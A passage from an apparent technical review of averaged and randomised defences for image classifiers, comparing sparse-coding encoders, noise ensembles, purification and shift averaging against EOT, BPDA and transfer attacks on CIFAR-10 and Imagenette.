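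The attacks also do not target the averaged prediction directly. They use EOT but scale each draw's gradient to the same length before averaging. Bakiskan and colleagues found this more effective than plain EOT but give no reason. A plausible explanation is that misclassified draws dominate plain EOT, as draw 3 did in the cat example, and scaling gives the other draws more weight.

### The strongest attack used a different decoder

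All the attacks below have a budget of 8/255. Accuracy is in percent, over all CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Attack on the full defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.06 |
| White-box, treating encoder and decoder together as the identity | 79.48 |
| White-box, treating only the threshold step as the identity | 63.72 |
| White-box, with a smooth substitute for the threshold step | 61.28 |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained classifier | 57.76 |
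| Transfer from a model with the same encoder and an unsupervised decoder | 39.53 |

The threshold step has no useful gradient, so the three white-box attacks use BPDA, each in a different way. The strongest attack reduces accuracy to 61.28%. One sentence in the paper gives this figure as 60.28%, but it is 61.28% in two of the paper's tables and in the shorter 2021 conference version, *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues.

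The next row gives reason to doubt the 61.28% result, which would otherwise be excellent, at about 19 percentage points above the adversarially trained network in the same comparison. An attacker who ignored the encoder and computed the perturbation on an ordinary adversarially trained classifier did more damage than one who had every weight. A white-box attacker can run any attack that a black-box attacker can, so the weaker white-box result means that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist, and that the gradients through this encoder are at least partly masked.

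The last attack gets around the masking with a substitute model. The attacker keeps the dictionary but trains a new decoder to reproduce the original picture, and then a new classifier behind it. Because the encoder and new decoder together return a blurry copy of the picture, the attacker can treat them as the identity and still get useful gradients. This approximation fails on the main design (79.48%), whose decoder is not trained to reproduce the picture. The perturbation carries over because both models share the encoder, so changes to the top 50 reach either decoder. Bakiskan and colleagues found that this attack corrupts a larger share of patches than the white-box attack does.

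An attacker therefore doesn't need the defender's decoder or classifier to bring accuracy below 40%. The dictionary and suitable training pictures are enough.

Giving the transfer attack more computation lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell from 39.53% to 38.93% with 100 steps instead of 20, to 39.25% with 100 draws per step instead of 40, and to 39.38% with ten random starting points instead of one. This suggests that this attack was close to its limit, though a different one might do better. An attacker could also try both the white-box and the transfer attack on every picture and use whichever works. The tables list each attack separately, so accuracy against this combination could be lower than any figure in them.

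### Comparison with adversarial training

For comparison, Bakiskan and colleagues trained the same ResNet-32 classifier with three kinds of adversarial training. Two of these are R+FGSM, a fast version that generates each adversarial example in a single step, and TRADES, whose loss balances clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under the attacks tried.

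| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.10 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.41 | 42.05 |
| Adversarial training with R+FGSM | 80.86 | 42.42 |
| TRADES | 75.17 | 45.79 |
| Sparse encoder, ten draws | 80.06 | 39.53 |

The sparse encoder comes impressively close to adversarial training without training on adversarial examples, but it is still the least robust of the four defences. It also has no clear advantage in clean accuracy over the two standard versions. The conference version describes its result as a little worse than the benchmarks, and adversarial training has improved a lot since 2020.

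The attacks in this comparison differed. The adversarially trained networks faced PGD with 100 steps and 50 random starts. The sparse encoder faced 20 steps and one start, with 40 draws per step, because each of its gradients takes more computation. The attacks used roughly equal total computation, which is a fair way to limit them, but it does not ensure that they came equally close to the true minimum.

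The encoder did better than the methods it was compared with on larger pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, here at 160 by 160 pixels. The encoder used 8-by-8 patches and 1,000 atoms.

| Attack budget on Imagenette | No defence | Adversarial training with PGD | TRADES | Sparse encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 89.35 | 80.97 | 80.08 | 79.36 |
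| 2/255 | 11.44 | 75.31 | 75.67 | 76.03 |
| 4/255 | 0.28 | 68.81 | 70.75 | 72.81 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 53.32 | 59.46 | 65.45 |

The lead of 6 percentage points at 8/255 is too large to be due to which test pictures happened to be chosen. Bakiskan suggests that a patch covers a smaller part of an Imagenette picture, so patches vary less and the encoder loses less information. But the attack on the sparse encoder was again the transfer attack with its default settings, and the designers report no results with stronger settings for Imagenette. They also report no Imagenette results for different ensemble sizes, so we can't tell from the lead whether averaging helped.

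### How much of the robustness comes from averaging

Bakiskan and colleagues retrained the model with one part of the encoder removed at a time, and with other values of T and p. The second column below shows the average number of coefficients per patch left after the first two steps, before the threshold.

| Encoder | Kept per patch | Clean | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design (T = 50, p = 0.95) | 2.5 | 80.06 | 61.28 | 39.53 |
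| Without thresholds and signs | 2.5 | 81.68 | 38.48 | 37.95 |
| Without selecting the top 50 | 25 | 65.72 | 23.35 | 29.95 |
| Without dropout (T = 50, p = 0) | 50 | 76.93 | 76.61 | 34.68 |
| T = 10, p = 0.75 | 2.5 | 84.78 | 64.14 | 36.40 |
| T = 5, p = 0.5 | 2.5 | 85.26 | 67.70 | 38.63 |
| T = 1, p = 0 | 1 | 81.48 | 65.82 | 39.42 |

The white-box column is a poor guide to robustness. Without dropout, the white-box attack only reduces accuracy from 76.93% to 76.61%, while the transfer attack reduces the same model's accuracy to 34.68%. Removing the thresholds and signs lowers accuracy under the white-box attack from 61.28% to 38.48%, but lowers the worst result by only 1.6 points. Most of the apparent benefit of the thresholds and signs against the white-box attack therefore seems to be masking.

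Under the strongest attack, the full design does 4.85 points better than the version without dropout. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness and averaging, because removing dropout changes several things at once. Every patch keeps 50 coefficients instead of two or three, the decoder and classifier are never trained on randomly thinned codes, and averaging has no effect because all draws are identical.

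The last row of the table suggests that the number of surviving coefficients matters most. With T = 1 and no dropout, the encoder keeps only the strongest match in each patch. It is deterministic and needs one forward pass, yet it reaches 39.42% under the transfer attack, compared with 39.53% for the full design with ten draws, a difference of 11 pictures out of 10,000. Bakiskan and colleagues note that the results depend little on T and p as long as the expected number of surviving coefficients stays roughly the same.

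Randomness made a larger difference with an unsupervised decoder, which is the less robust of the two versions. The randomised encoder kept 30.01% accuracy under its worst attack, and the deterministic one with T = 1 kept 19.64%. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that randomness is far more important in this version. The gap of more than 10 points is the best evidence in their experiments that the random encoder helps against a strong attack, but randomness at test time may not explain all of it, because the two models also use different values of T and only the randomised one was trained with random codes.

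Randomness did not help without the rest of the encoder. Bakiskan and colleagues added more channels to the first layer of an ordinary classifier and applied dropout with probability 0.95 to that layer at test time. The classifier's accuracy was 88.22% on clean inputs but fell to 0.08% under a white-box attack.

The effect of averaging is easier to estimate on clean pictures. The version without dropout classified 76.93% of them correctly. If one draw of the full design was right on about 75%, random deletion alone lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and averaging ten draws more than made up for that loss. Changing the settings is an easier way to raise clean accuracy. With T = 5 and p = 0.5, the design reached 85.26%, about 5 points above the chosen version, but lost 0.9 points under the transfer attack.

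No row isolates the effect of averaging under the worst attack. A test of that would use a single trained model and a fixed set of pictures from the transfer attack, and change only E. The adversarial curve would be this test if the unnamed attack behind it was the transfer attack. If it was the white-box attack, the curve shows only that averaging helps against an attacker with poor gradients.

### The 2021 version without randomness

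The same group soon tested a design without randomness in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021). It kept the dictionary, the selection of the strongest coefficients and the thresholds, but left out dropout and averaging. With T = 15, clean accuracy was 85.45% and adversarial accuracy at 8/255 was 37.33%. This was 5.4 points higher on clean images and 2.2 points lower under attack than the randomised design, with one forward pass instead of ten.

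However, the two adversarial figures come from different attacks. In 2021 the designers attacked the model directly, with 40 steps and 100 random starts. They also passed gradients through the top 2T coefficients instead of only the top T, so the attack could account for atoms just outside the selection. They give no figure for the transfer attack from an unsupervised decoder, which had been the strongest attack in 2020.

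The number of random starts turned out to matter a great deal. Both papers tested an encoder with T = 1 and no dropout, which allows a comparison:

| White-box attack on T = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2020: 20 steps, 1 start | 65.82 |
| 2021: 1,000 steps, 1 start | 59.91 |
| 2021: 40 steps, 10 starts | 44.79 |
| 2021: 40 steps, 100 starts | 34.89 |

These two networks were trained separately, with clean accuracies of 81.48% and 81.81%, and the attacks differ in some details. Still, a fifty-fold increase in steps lowered accuracy much less than using more starting points did. A single run probably gets stuck on this encoder because a small change to the picture often changes no sign, so the loss stays flat. The networks with adversarial training behaved differently. Under the same kind of loss, the basic one had 42.05% accuracy against 50 starts in 2020 and 42.03% against 100 starts in 2021.

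Going from 10 to 100 starts still lowered the T = 1 encoder's adversarial accuracy by 9.9 points and the T = 15 encoder's from 46.89% to 38.43%, so there is little reason to think that 100 starts found the true minimum for either. The reported adversarial accuracies of the deterministic design are therefore best read as upper limits.

In 2020, the strongest attack on the T = 1 encoder was the transfer attack, which reduced it to 39.42%. A year later, a direct attack with 100 starts reduced a similar encoder to 34.89%. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on the randomised encoder. Its ten-start test in 2020 used the transfer attack, and its white-box result of 61.28% comes from a single start. Its lead of 2.2 points over the T = 15 version could easily disappear if both were attacked with the same effort.

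The results also vary with T in ways that look partly like noise. The lowest accuracy for each value of T ranges from 32.63% at T = 20 to 37.48% at T = 2, with no consistent trend as T increases. Neither paper reports the variation between repeated training runs. A difference of two or three points between a randomised and a deterministic encoder is therefore weak evidence that averaging helps.

The deterministic design did better than adversarial training against other kinds of perturbation. With a Euclidean budget of 0.6, it kept 60.47% accuracy, compared with 52.09% for adversarial training. With a budget of 30 on the sum of all pixel changes, the figures were 47.13% and 19.98%. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that every kind of perturbation affects the code in the same way, by switching signs on or off, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for one kind. Averaging does not explain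 this advantage, because the deterministic design does not use it.

One black-box result shows how misleading a weak attack can be. The ZOO attack estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the scores change. It succeeded on 7% of the pictures tried against the sparse encoder and on 100% against the adversarially trained networks. The designers did not present this as robustness. They noted that their encoder hardly reacts to a change in one pixel, so the attack cannot estimate useful gradients.

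### Later evidence

The 2022 dissertation presents the two designs together but repeats the earlier results and adds no new attack on the randomised one. All published tests of either design seem to come from the group that built them. That is a weak basis for trust in this field, where outsiders' tests have often broken front ends of this kind. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), which studies a different front end that resists gradient attacks, notes that strong adaptive attacks have routinely broken defences that lack a proof of robustness.

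Later work gives some support to sparsity itself. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared principal component analysis, in which every feature normally depends on all pixels, with a sparse version in which each feature depends on only some of them. Both methods reduce a picture to a small number of features before it is classified. Under strong white-box and black-box attacks, accuracy fell more slowly with the sparse version. Neither method needs random draws or averaging, so the result is consistent with the 2020 ablations, in which an encoder that kept one coefficient per patch did as well as ten averaged draws.

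## Other averaged defences in their designers' tests

The designers of the sparse encoder published no test that held its strongest attack fixed and changed only the number of draws. Designers of other averaged defences have come closer to doing this. Such a test can show how the ensemble size E affects accuracy under a given attack, but it can't rule out a better attack. For one defence below, a better attack reversed the effect of E.

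The defences differ in what they randomise. Random Self-Ensemble, by Liu and colleagues, adds noise inside the network. Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (*Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, 2023) round pixel values and features at random. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (*Stochastic Security*, 2020) put the image through a long series of noisy steps before an ordinary classifier labels it. Lao and colleagues shift the image by a few pixels. Koziak and Guo (*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026) filter it at random.

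| Defence | What changes between draws | What the defender averages | Training of the classifier | How the attack treats the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Noise before every convolution layer | Probabilities, 50 draws | Clean pictures, same noise | C&W attack adapted to the noise |
| Farkya and colleagues | Rounding of pixels and features | Outputs, 16 draws | Clean pictures, same rounding | EOT with up to 16 draws |
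| Hill and colleagues | Noise in 1,500 purification steps | Logits, 150 draws | Clean pictures, no noise | BPDA and EOT on the mean logits, 15 draws |
| Lao and colleagues | Shifts, in a fixed list | Internal features | Adversarial training in the main test | PGD, with or without gradients through every shift |
| Koziak and Guo | Filters, noise, colour and geometry | Probabilities, weighted | Existing classifier that keeps adapting | Mostly transfer attacks |

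### Gains that reverse under stronger attacks

Liu and colleagues used the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, which has no fixed budget. It searches for a picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′)

where g is a penalty that stays high until the classifier fails. A larger c makes the attacker accept more distortion in return for success. The version used here also took the random noise into account. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for five values of c:

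| Defence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.38 | 8.93 | 5.06 | 3.56 | 2.19 |
| Best earlier defence in the comparison | 75.06 | 47.93 | 30.94 | 20.69 | 13.50 |
| Random Self-Ensemble, 50 draws | 90.00 | 86.06 | 79.44 | 67.19 | 34.75 |

The gains over earlier defences are large, but those defences were weak. In a separate comparison by the designers, adversarial training with PGD was slightly more robust, though training took about ten times as long.

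They measured the effect of averaging by comparing 50 draws with one. Averaging added about 8 percentage points for c below 0.4 and reduced accuracy for c above 1, where the average distortion exceeded 0.93 in Euclidean distance. They suggest that a strong attack makes most draws wrong, so a single lucky draw does better than the group. This follows from the margin argument. Every column in the table above has a c of 0.2 or less, so the main results all come from the range where averaging helps. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, well past the point where averaging stopped helping.

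When the designers added noise only at test time, accuracy was about 20% even on clean images, despite the averaging. When they added noise only in training, accuracy fell under weak attacks. They use Jensen's inequality to justify training with noise, since lowering the expected loss of a single draw also limits the loss of the average.

Farkya and colleagues instead varied the number of draws the attacker used. Their defence assigns each pixel value at random to one of 16 levels, with nearer levels more likely, and does the same to the features just before the final classifier. A term in the training loss rewards diversity between draws. At a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.1% against an attacker using one draw and 53.13% against an attacker using 16.

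The defender, like the attacker, probably used one draw in one test and 16 in the other, so the comparison may mix the effects of two changes. Clean accuracy was 78.80% in the one-draw test and 85.93% in the other, and the attacker's draws cannot affect accuracy on clean pictures. The attack was also not very strong. It left the undefended network with 7.81% accuracy at a budget of 0.02 and 5.54% at 0.1, whereas a good PGD attack normally brings an undefended CIFAR-10 network to about zero at a budget well below 0.1.

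### Judging a defence by its average

The purifier of Hill and colleagues uses an energy-based model, a network U that gives each picture a single number, its energy. Training on unlabelled pictures makes the energy low for natural ones. Starting from the input, the defender repeats the following step 1,500 times:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + τ zₖ

The gradient term moves the picture towards lower energy, and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise, with τ = 0.01. The steps gradually erase the input, so the aim is to stop after the perturbation has disappeared but before the object has. Running up to about 100 steps gave almost no protection, while running 1,500 reduced clean accuracy from 95.30% to 84.12%.

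Because the noise makes every run different, Hill and colleagues had to decide what counts as a successful attack. Researchers often checked a randomised defence with a single draw, or with the 10 to 30 draws the attacker used. Suppose the defence mislabels a certain picture by chance in 2% of such checks. An evaluator who checks after each of 50 attack steps and stops at the first error will record a success with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, even if the perturbation does nothing.

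They therefore argue that evaluations should test the limiting classifier. In their experiments, the labels of some pictures varied with about 10 draws but were consistently right with about 150. Using 150 draws at every attack step would have taken too much computation, so they computed gradients from 15 draws and used the same 15 to check for errors. They counted an attack as successful only if the average over 150 draws was also wrong.

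This is a sound way to separate the effect of the perturbation from chance, but the result applies only to users who also run about 150 draws. A user who runs ten can still get errors from chance.

Under an attack with five restarts over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, adversarial accuracy at 8/255 was 54.90%. The paper lists 45.8% for standard adversarial training and 56.43% for TRADES. When the perturbation was computed on the undefended classifier alone, accuracy was 78.91%. These results were impressive at the time for a defence that could protect an existing classifier without retraining.

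The main attack, however, used BPDA with the identity function in place of all 1,500 steps. Hill later co-wrote *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026), which replaces this approximation with the exact gradient. The method saves the picture after each step and recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass, so the graphics memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps.

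They also retrained the energy model with a smooth activation function. The original model's activation function is piecewise linear, so its energy gradient is constant almost everywhere near a given picture. The exact derivative of a step is then the identity, so exact gradients are no better than BPDA.

Du and colleagues saved the attacked pictures and classified the same ones with different numbers of draws, which isolates the effect of E. They used 510 CIFAR-10 pictures, with these accuracies for the smooth version:

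| Attack | E = 1 | E = 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.88 | 84.51 | +8.63 |
| BPDA, Euclidean budget 0.5 | 63.33 | 73.13 | +9.80 |
| BPDA, 8/255 | 44.14 | 49.80 | +5.66 |
| Exact gradients, Euclidean budget 0.5 | 41.96 | 41.76 | −0.20 |
| Exact gradients, 8/255 | 8.43 | 6.08 | −2.35 |

All four attacks used EOT with 20 draws. Averaging helps when the attack is weak, makes no difference when single-draw accuracy is about 42%, and hurts when most draws are wrong. With ten classes, the break-even point can be below 50%, as it is here. The last change is only 12 pictures, but the pattern across the rows matches the theory. At 8/255, a designer who ran only the BPDA attack would have concluded that averaging makes the defence more robust.

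The 6.08% figure doesn't strictly apply to the original purifier, which kept 53.5% under BPDA when Du and colleagues retested it with 50 draws. But the smooth version kept a similar 49.80% under BPDA before exact gradients lowered that figure, so the original's result is probably largely due to the lack of useful gradients. An attacker could try using the smooth activation in the backward pass only.

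### Do errors cancel across shifted copies?

Lao and colleagues average features over every shift of up to d pixels in each direction, so their defence is deterministic and an attacker has no randomness to average out. It still belongs in this comparison because the argument for it is about averaging.

Let n be the attacker's perturbation and let vᵢ be the change it causes in the features of the i-th shifted copy, after alignment with the original picture. For small perturbations, the change in the averaged features is approximately the mean of the vᵢ. Its expected squared length is

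(1/N²) · ( Σᵢ E‖vᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ )

where N is the number of shifts. The second sum measures how far the changes point the same way. If it is small compared with the first, the typical length of the averaged change is 1/√N of the length for one copy. With d = 3 there are 49 shifts, and the error would shrink to a seventh.

The condition is doubtful, because an attacker benefits from finding a perturbation that affects all copies alike. Lao and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet network with a PGD attack that followed the gradients through every shift. The average correlation between pairs of changes ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 across layers. They took this as support for their assumption because the values are far from 1. They also noted that a proper check would compare the two sums directly.

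The correlations are less reassuring with 49 shifts. If all the changes have the same length and each pair has correlation ρ, the second sum is 48ρ times the first, or between 4 and 19 times as large. The averaged change is then √((1 + 48ρ)/49) times as long as the change in a single copy. This ratio is 0.33 for the lowest correlation and 0.65 for the highest, compared with 0.14 for uncorrelated changes. Adding more shifts barely helps, because the ratio can't fall below √ρ, which is 0.30 to 0.64 here.

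A classifier fails when the features move far enough towards the wrong class, so the length of the change is also not quite the right quantity. Suppose that each copy's change has a component of 3 towards the wrong class, plus an unrelated part of length 10 that differs between copies. The correlation between copies is only 9/109 = 0.08. Averaging 49 copies shrinks the unrelated part to 1.4 but leaves the harmful component at 3, so an attack can keep its full effect even when correlations are low.

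In a separate experiment with the image encoder DINO, the distance between clean and attacked features fell from 12.30 without shifts to 5.29, 3.50, 2.64 and 2.12 for d = 1 to 4. The 1/√N rule predicts 4.10, 2.46, 1.76 and 1.37. The errors cancelled less than predicted, and the relative gap widened as N grew, even though the paper doesn't describe this attack as adaptive.

### What remains when the attacker uses every shift

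The most informative accuracy results come from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Lao and colleagues include test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) for comparison, an earlier method that averages the network's outputs over transformed copies of the picture. In the column "Worst of several", a picture counts as correct only if it is still classified correctly under every attack in a group.

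| Defence | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Worst of several | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.02 | 48.22 | 46.37 | 45.90 | 44.11 |
| With output averaging (TTE) | 85.25 | 53.00 | 51.65 | 50.60 | – |
| With averaged features | 84.93 | 56.08 | 55.17 | 53.68 | 49.78 |
| With averaged features, attacker uses every shift | 84.93 | 53.58 | 52.39 | 50.95 | – |

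Averaging the features added 8.8 percentage points under ordinary PGD with 100 steps, and 6.0 of those points remained when the attacker followed the gradients through every forward pass. This is better evidence for averaging than most designers have offered, because the defence has no randomness, the attacker's gradients are exact, and the network was already somewhat robust without averaging. The gain also fits the theoretical case in which averaging over nearby inputs smooths a network's irregular decision boundaries.

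This result still covers only one kind of attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that combines two versions of PGD with two other methods, is usually stronger than PGD alone. The undefended network's accuracy was 44.11% under AutoAttack and 46.37% under PGD. Averaging raised the AutoAttack figure to 49.78%, but the table has no entry for AutoAttack through every shift. If knowing the shifts lowered that figure by the same 2.8 points as it did for PGD, about half of the 5.7-point gain would remain, though a stronger attack could remove more.

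TTE's 51.65% was measured against an attacker who did not use its transformations, so it is comparable with 55.17%, not 52.39%. Averaged features therefore lead by 3.5 points, but alignment probably explains little of that lead. In these tests the averaging takes place just before the last linear layer, and a standard ResNet-18 first reduces each feature map to its mean over all positions, which barely changes when the map shifts by a few pixels. The method should therefore be close to averaging logits over shifted copies, and the lead could come from the choice of transformations or from averaging logits instead of probabilities.

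Alignment matters more when averaging happens earlier. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 8.51% without the defence, 16.91% with averaging after the initial convolution, 24.88% after the second block of layers and 21.76% after the third. Lao and colleagues suggest that deeper features no longer move with the image. With rotations instead, accuracy fell from 20.01% to 15.15% as d rose from 1 to 3, so adding copies does not help if they align badly.

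Some of the largest gains are the least convincing. On CIFAR-10, an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions, had 0.03% accuracy under PGD with no defence. With 9, 25 and 49 shifts, it reached 49.87%, 61.41% and 65.38%. This network had no adversarial training, yet it appears more robust than the adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same defence. This is probably because the attacker ignored the shifts, so a small shift often stopped the perturbation from working. Random resizing and padding relied on the same effect.

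Lao and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are impractical because the memory needed for one ImageNet image rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. An attacker can avoid most of this increase by computing the averaged features first, then passing the gradient back through one shifted copy at a time and adding up the results. This gives the same gradient with roughly the memory of a single copy, but takes longer.

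### Random draws in 2026

Koziak and Guo average over random draws, but weight them unequally. Their method, SAFER, is for classifiers that keep updating themselves on the unlabelled pictures they receive, so a successful attack can also damage later predictions. SAFER makes several random copies of each picture and applies at least one blur or frequency filter to each copy. It then measures how well the features of each version, including the original, correlate with those of the others. It discards the version with the lowest correlation and averages the probabilities from the rest, giving more weight to those that agree.

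Filtering is meant to weaken the perturbation in every copy, so that the unfiltered original stands out. In tests against perturbations computed in advance on another network, this weighting consistently did better than a plain average. But when Koziak and Guo used EOT to attack through the random filters, most of the gain disappeared, whichever averaging rule they used. A perturbation that survives the filters presumably makes the copies agree on the wrong class, and weights based on agreement can't correct for that.

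A defence can also use random draws without averaging them. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, build a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators and align with one another over several steps. The units start in random states, but the published settings use an ensemble size of 1, so each prediction comes from a single run. Only the attacker averages, using EOT with 20 draws.

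Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, at 8/255, the network kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five trained models, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 75.28% of the top adversarially trained model on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, although that model faced the standard version of AutoAttack. As with the sparse encoder, a transfer attack did more damage than the white-box attack. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, so the true adversarial accuracy must be lower than 76.63%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce it further.

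A variant trained with fixed starting states and slightly different training settings reached 76.81%, so the random starting states do not seem to be what makes the network hard to attack.

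## Independent attacks on averaged defences

Independent researchers attacking an averaged classifier first have to define a successful attack. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner compute each perturbation once, then classify the perturbed image in ten trials with fresh randomness. Each trial averages softmax outputs over 20 draws, and they report the mean accuracy across the ten trials.

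AutoAttack normally stops attacking an image at the first wrong prediction, so against a random classifier it can count a chance error as a success, as Hill and colleagues described. Sitawarin and colleagues ran it against a defence they had built for Imagenette. Accuracy was 85.46% when they retested AutoAttack's perturbations with fresh random draws, and 77.34% when they counted as an error every image that the defence got wrong at any point during the attack. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.34%. The difference comes mostly from what each attack maximises and how it handles noisy gradients.

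### Three objectives

Let pᵣ be the true class's probability in draw r, and let z̄ⱼ be the logit of class j averaged over the attacker's N draws. An attacker can try to maximise any of these:

mean loss (standard EOT) = (1/N) Σᵣ ( −log pᵣ )

loss of the mean softmax = −log( (1/N) Σᵣ pᵣ )

linear loss of the mean logits = (highest z̄ⱼ of any wrong class) − z̄ of the true class

To see how they differ, suppose there are two classes and the attacker has found two perturbations. Perturbation A leaves the true class's probability at 0.9 in 90% of draws but reduces it to one in a million in the other 10%. Perturbation B reduces it to 0.3 in every draw.

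| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Loss of the mean softmax | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Linear loss of the mean logits | −0.60 | 0.85 |
| Mean probability of the true class | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Averaged classifier | right | wrong |

An attacker who maximises the mean loss can choose a perturbation that fails over one that works. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so making a few misclassified draws extremely wrong can raise the mean loss more than getting most draws misclassified.

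Only the loss of the mean softmax is computed from the averaged output that the defender uses to classify. With two classes, this loss exceeds log 2 exactly when the averaged classifier is wrong. With more classes, it is a less exact measure of error because it does not depend on which wrong class has the highest probability.

The mean logits gave the right ranking in this example, but they can also mislead. If the bad draws under A gave the true class a probability of one in a billion, the mean logits would favour the wrong class, while the mean softmax would still give the true class 0.81. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, likewise warn defenders that averaging logits can give too much weight to the draws that an attack has affected most.

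Despite this mismatch, the mean logits can be the better target, because softmax flattens out when a draw is confident. The gradient of a draw's softmax probability contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the draw gives the true class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so confident, correct draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The linear loss has no such factor. Its gradient estimate is also unbiased as long as the highest-scoring wrong class stays the same, whereas the logarithm of a noisy average is biased.

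Sitawarin and colleagues compared the objectives on Imagenette with a budget of 16/255. These are the adversarial accuracies in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Objective | 200 steps, N = 5 | 200 steps, N = 10 | 200 steps, N = 20 | 800 steps, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 74.81 | 74.46 | 76.06 | 71.70 |
| Loss of the mean softmax | 73.82 | 70.71 | 68.51 | 65.06 |
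| Linear loss of the mean logits | 70.67 | 66.59 | 62.48 | 58.26 |

Increasing N from 5 to 20 did not improve standard EOT, but it improved the other two attacks by 5 and 8 percentage points. Evaluators often add draws to check whether an attack has reached its limit. With standard EOT, an evaluator using this check would have estimated the true adversarial accuracy at about 75%, which is far too high.

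### Gradient variance

An attacker who samples N draws gets only a noisy estimate of the gradient. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps of stochastic gradient descent is of the order

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the noise in each gradient estimate. When σ is large, the second term dominates, and the attacker needs four times as many steps to halve the error. Averaging over N draws divides σ by √N, which turns the second term into σ/√(NT). By this formula, it matters little whether the attacker spends extra gradient computations on draws or on steps. The formula is only a rough guide, because the loss of a neural network is not convex and these attacks use only the sign of each gradient.

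Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much those signs vary between draws. A sign is +1 or −1, so signs chosen by fair coin flips would have a variance of 1. The variance was 0.97 for standard EOT against their defence. If all pixel values were equally noisy, the sign from a single draw would match the more common sign only about 59% of the time.

Part of this noise came from the order of the transformations, which the defence shuffles for every draw. The attackers instead used one order for all draws within a step and chose a new order at the next step. This biases each gradient slightly but reduces the variance to 0.94, or about 62% agreement. Adversarial accuracy fell from 70.79% to 51.44% without any change to the objective.

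They reduced the effect of noise in two more ways. Their optimiser keeps six running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory, so earlier draws still influence the current step. They also halved the gradients that pass through the network's residual blocks, which gives more weight to the skip connections. This second technique comes from work on transfer attacks, and it fits this problem because a perturbation computed on one set of random draws has to work on another.

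### Random transformations with averaged softmax

Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build a strong defence for these tests. They started from 33 types of image transformation, including noise, blurring, compression and rotation, and used an automated search to choose how strongly to apply each one. The final Imagenette version used 18 types and selected 14 of them for each draw. Every transformation had a usable gradient, so the attacker did not need BPDA.

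| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46 | 61.13 |
| Standard EOT | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

On Imagenette, the new optimiser alone reduced accuracy to 23%. The linear loss and the change to the residual blocks reduced it to 51% without momentum. Only all three together reduced it to 6.34%, so an evaluator who tried only one of them could still have overestimated the defence.

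The new attack made much less difference on CIFAR-10, where standard EOT had already caused most of the loss in accuracy. The randomised classifier kept 29.91% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. That is a real gain against the attacks tried, but the defence lowered clean accuracy by 14 percentage points. A deterministic network with adversarial training kept 45.30% under attack, and its clean accuracy of 81.90% was slightly higher than the randomised classifier's.

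Combining the random defence with adversarial training did not close the gap. The combination reached 41.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 8.68% on Imagenette, where the deterministic network kept 37.10%. Adversarial training needs an attack that works quickly, and ten steps are usually enough for a deterministic network. Against the random defence, even the new attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, but only 50 were practical during training. Gradient noise therefore also hurts the defender, by making the network harder to train against good attacks.

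### Why BPDA overstated BaRT

This work started with BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019. BaRT applies several random transformations one after another and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions. Raff and colleagues reported that it had 24 times the adversarial accuracy of earlier defences.

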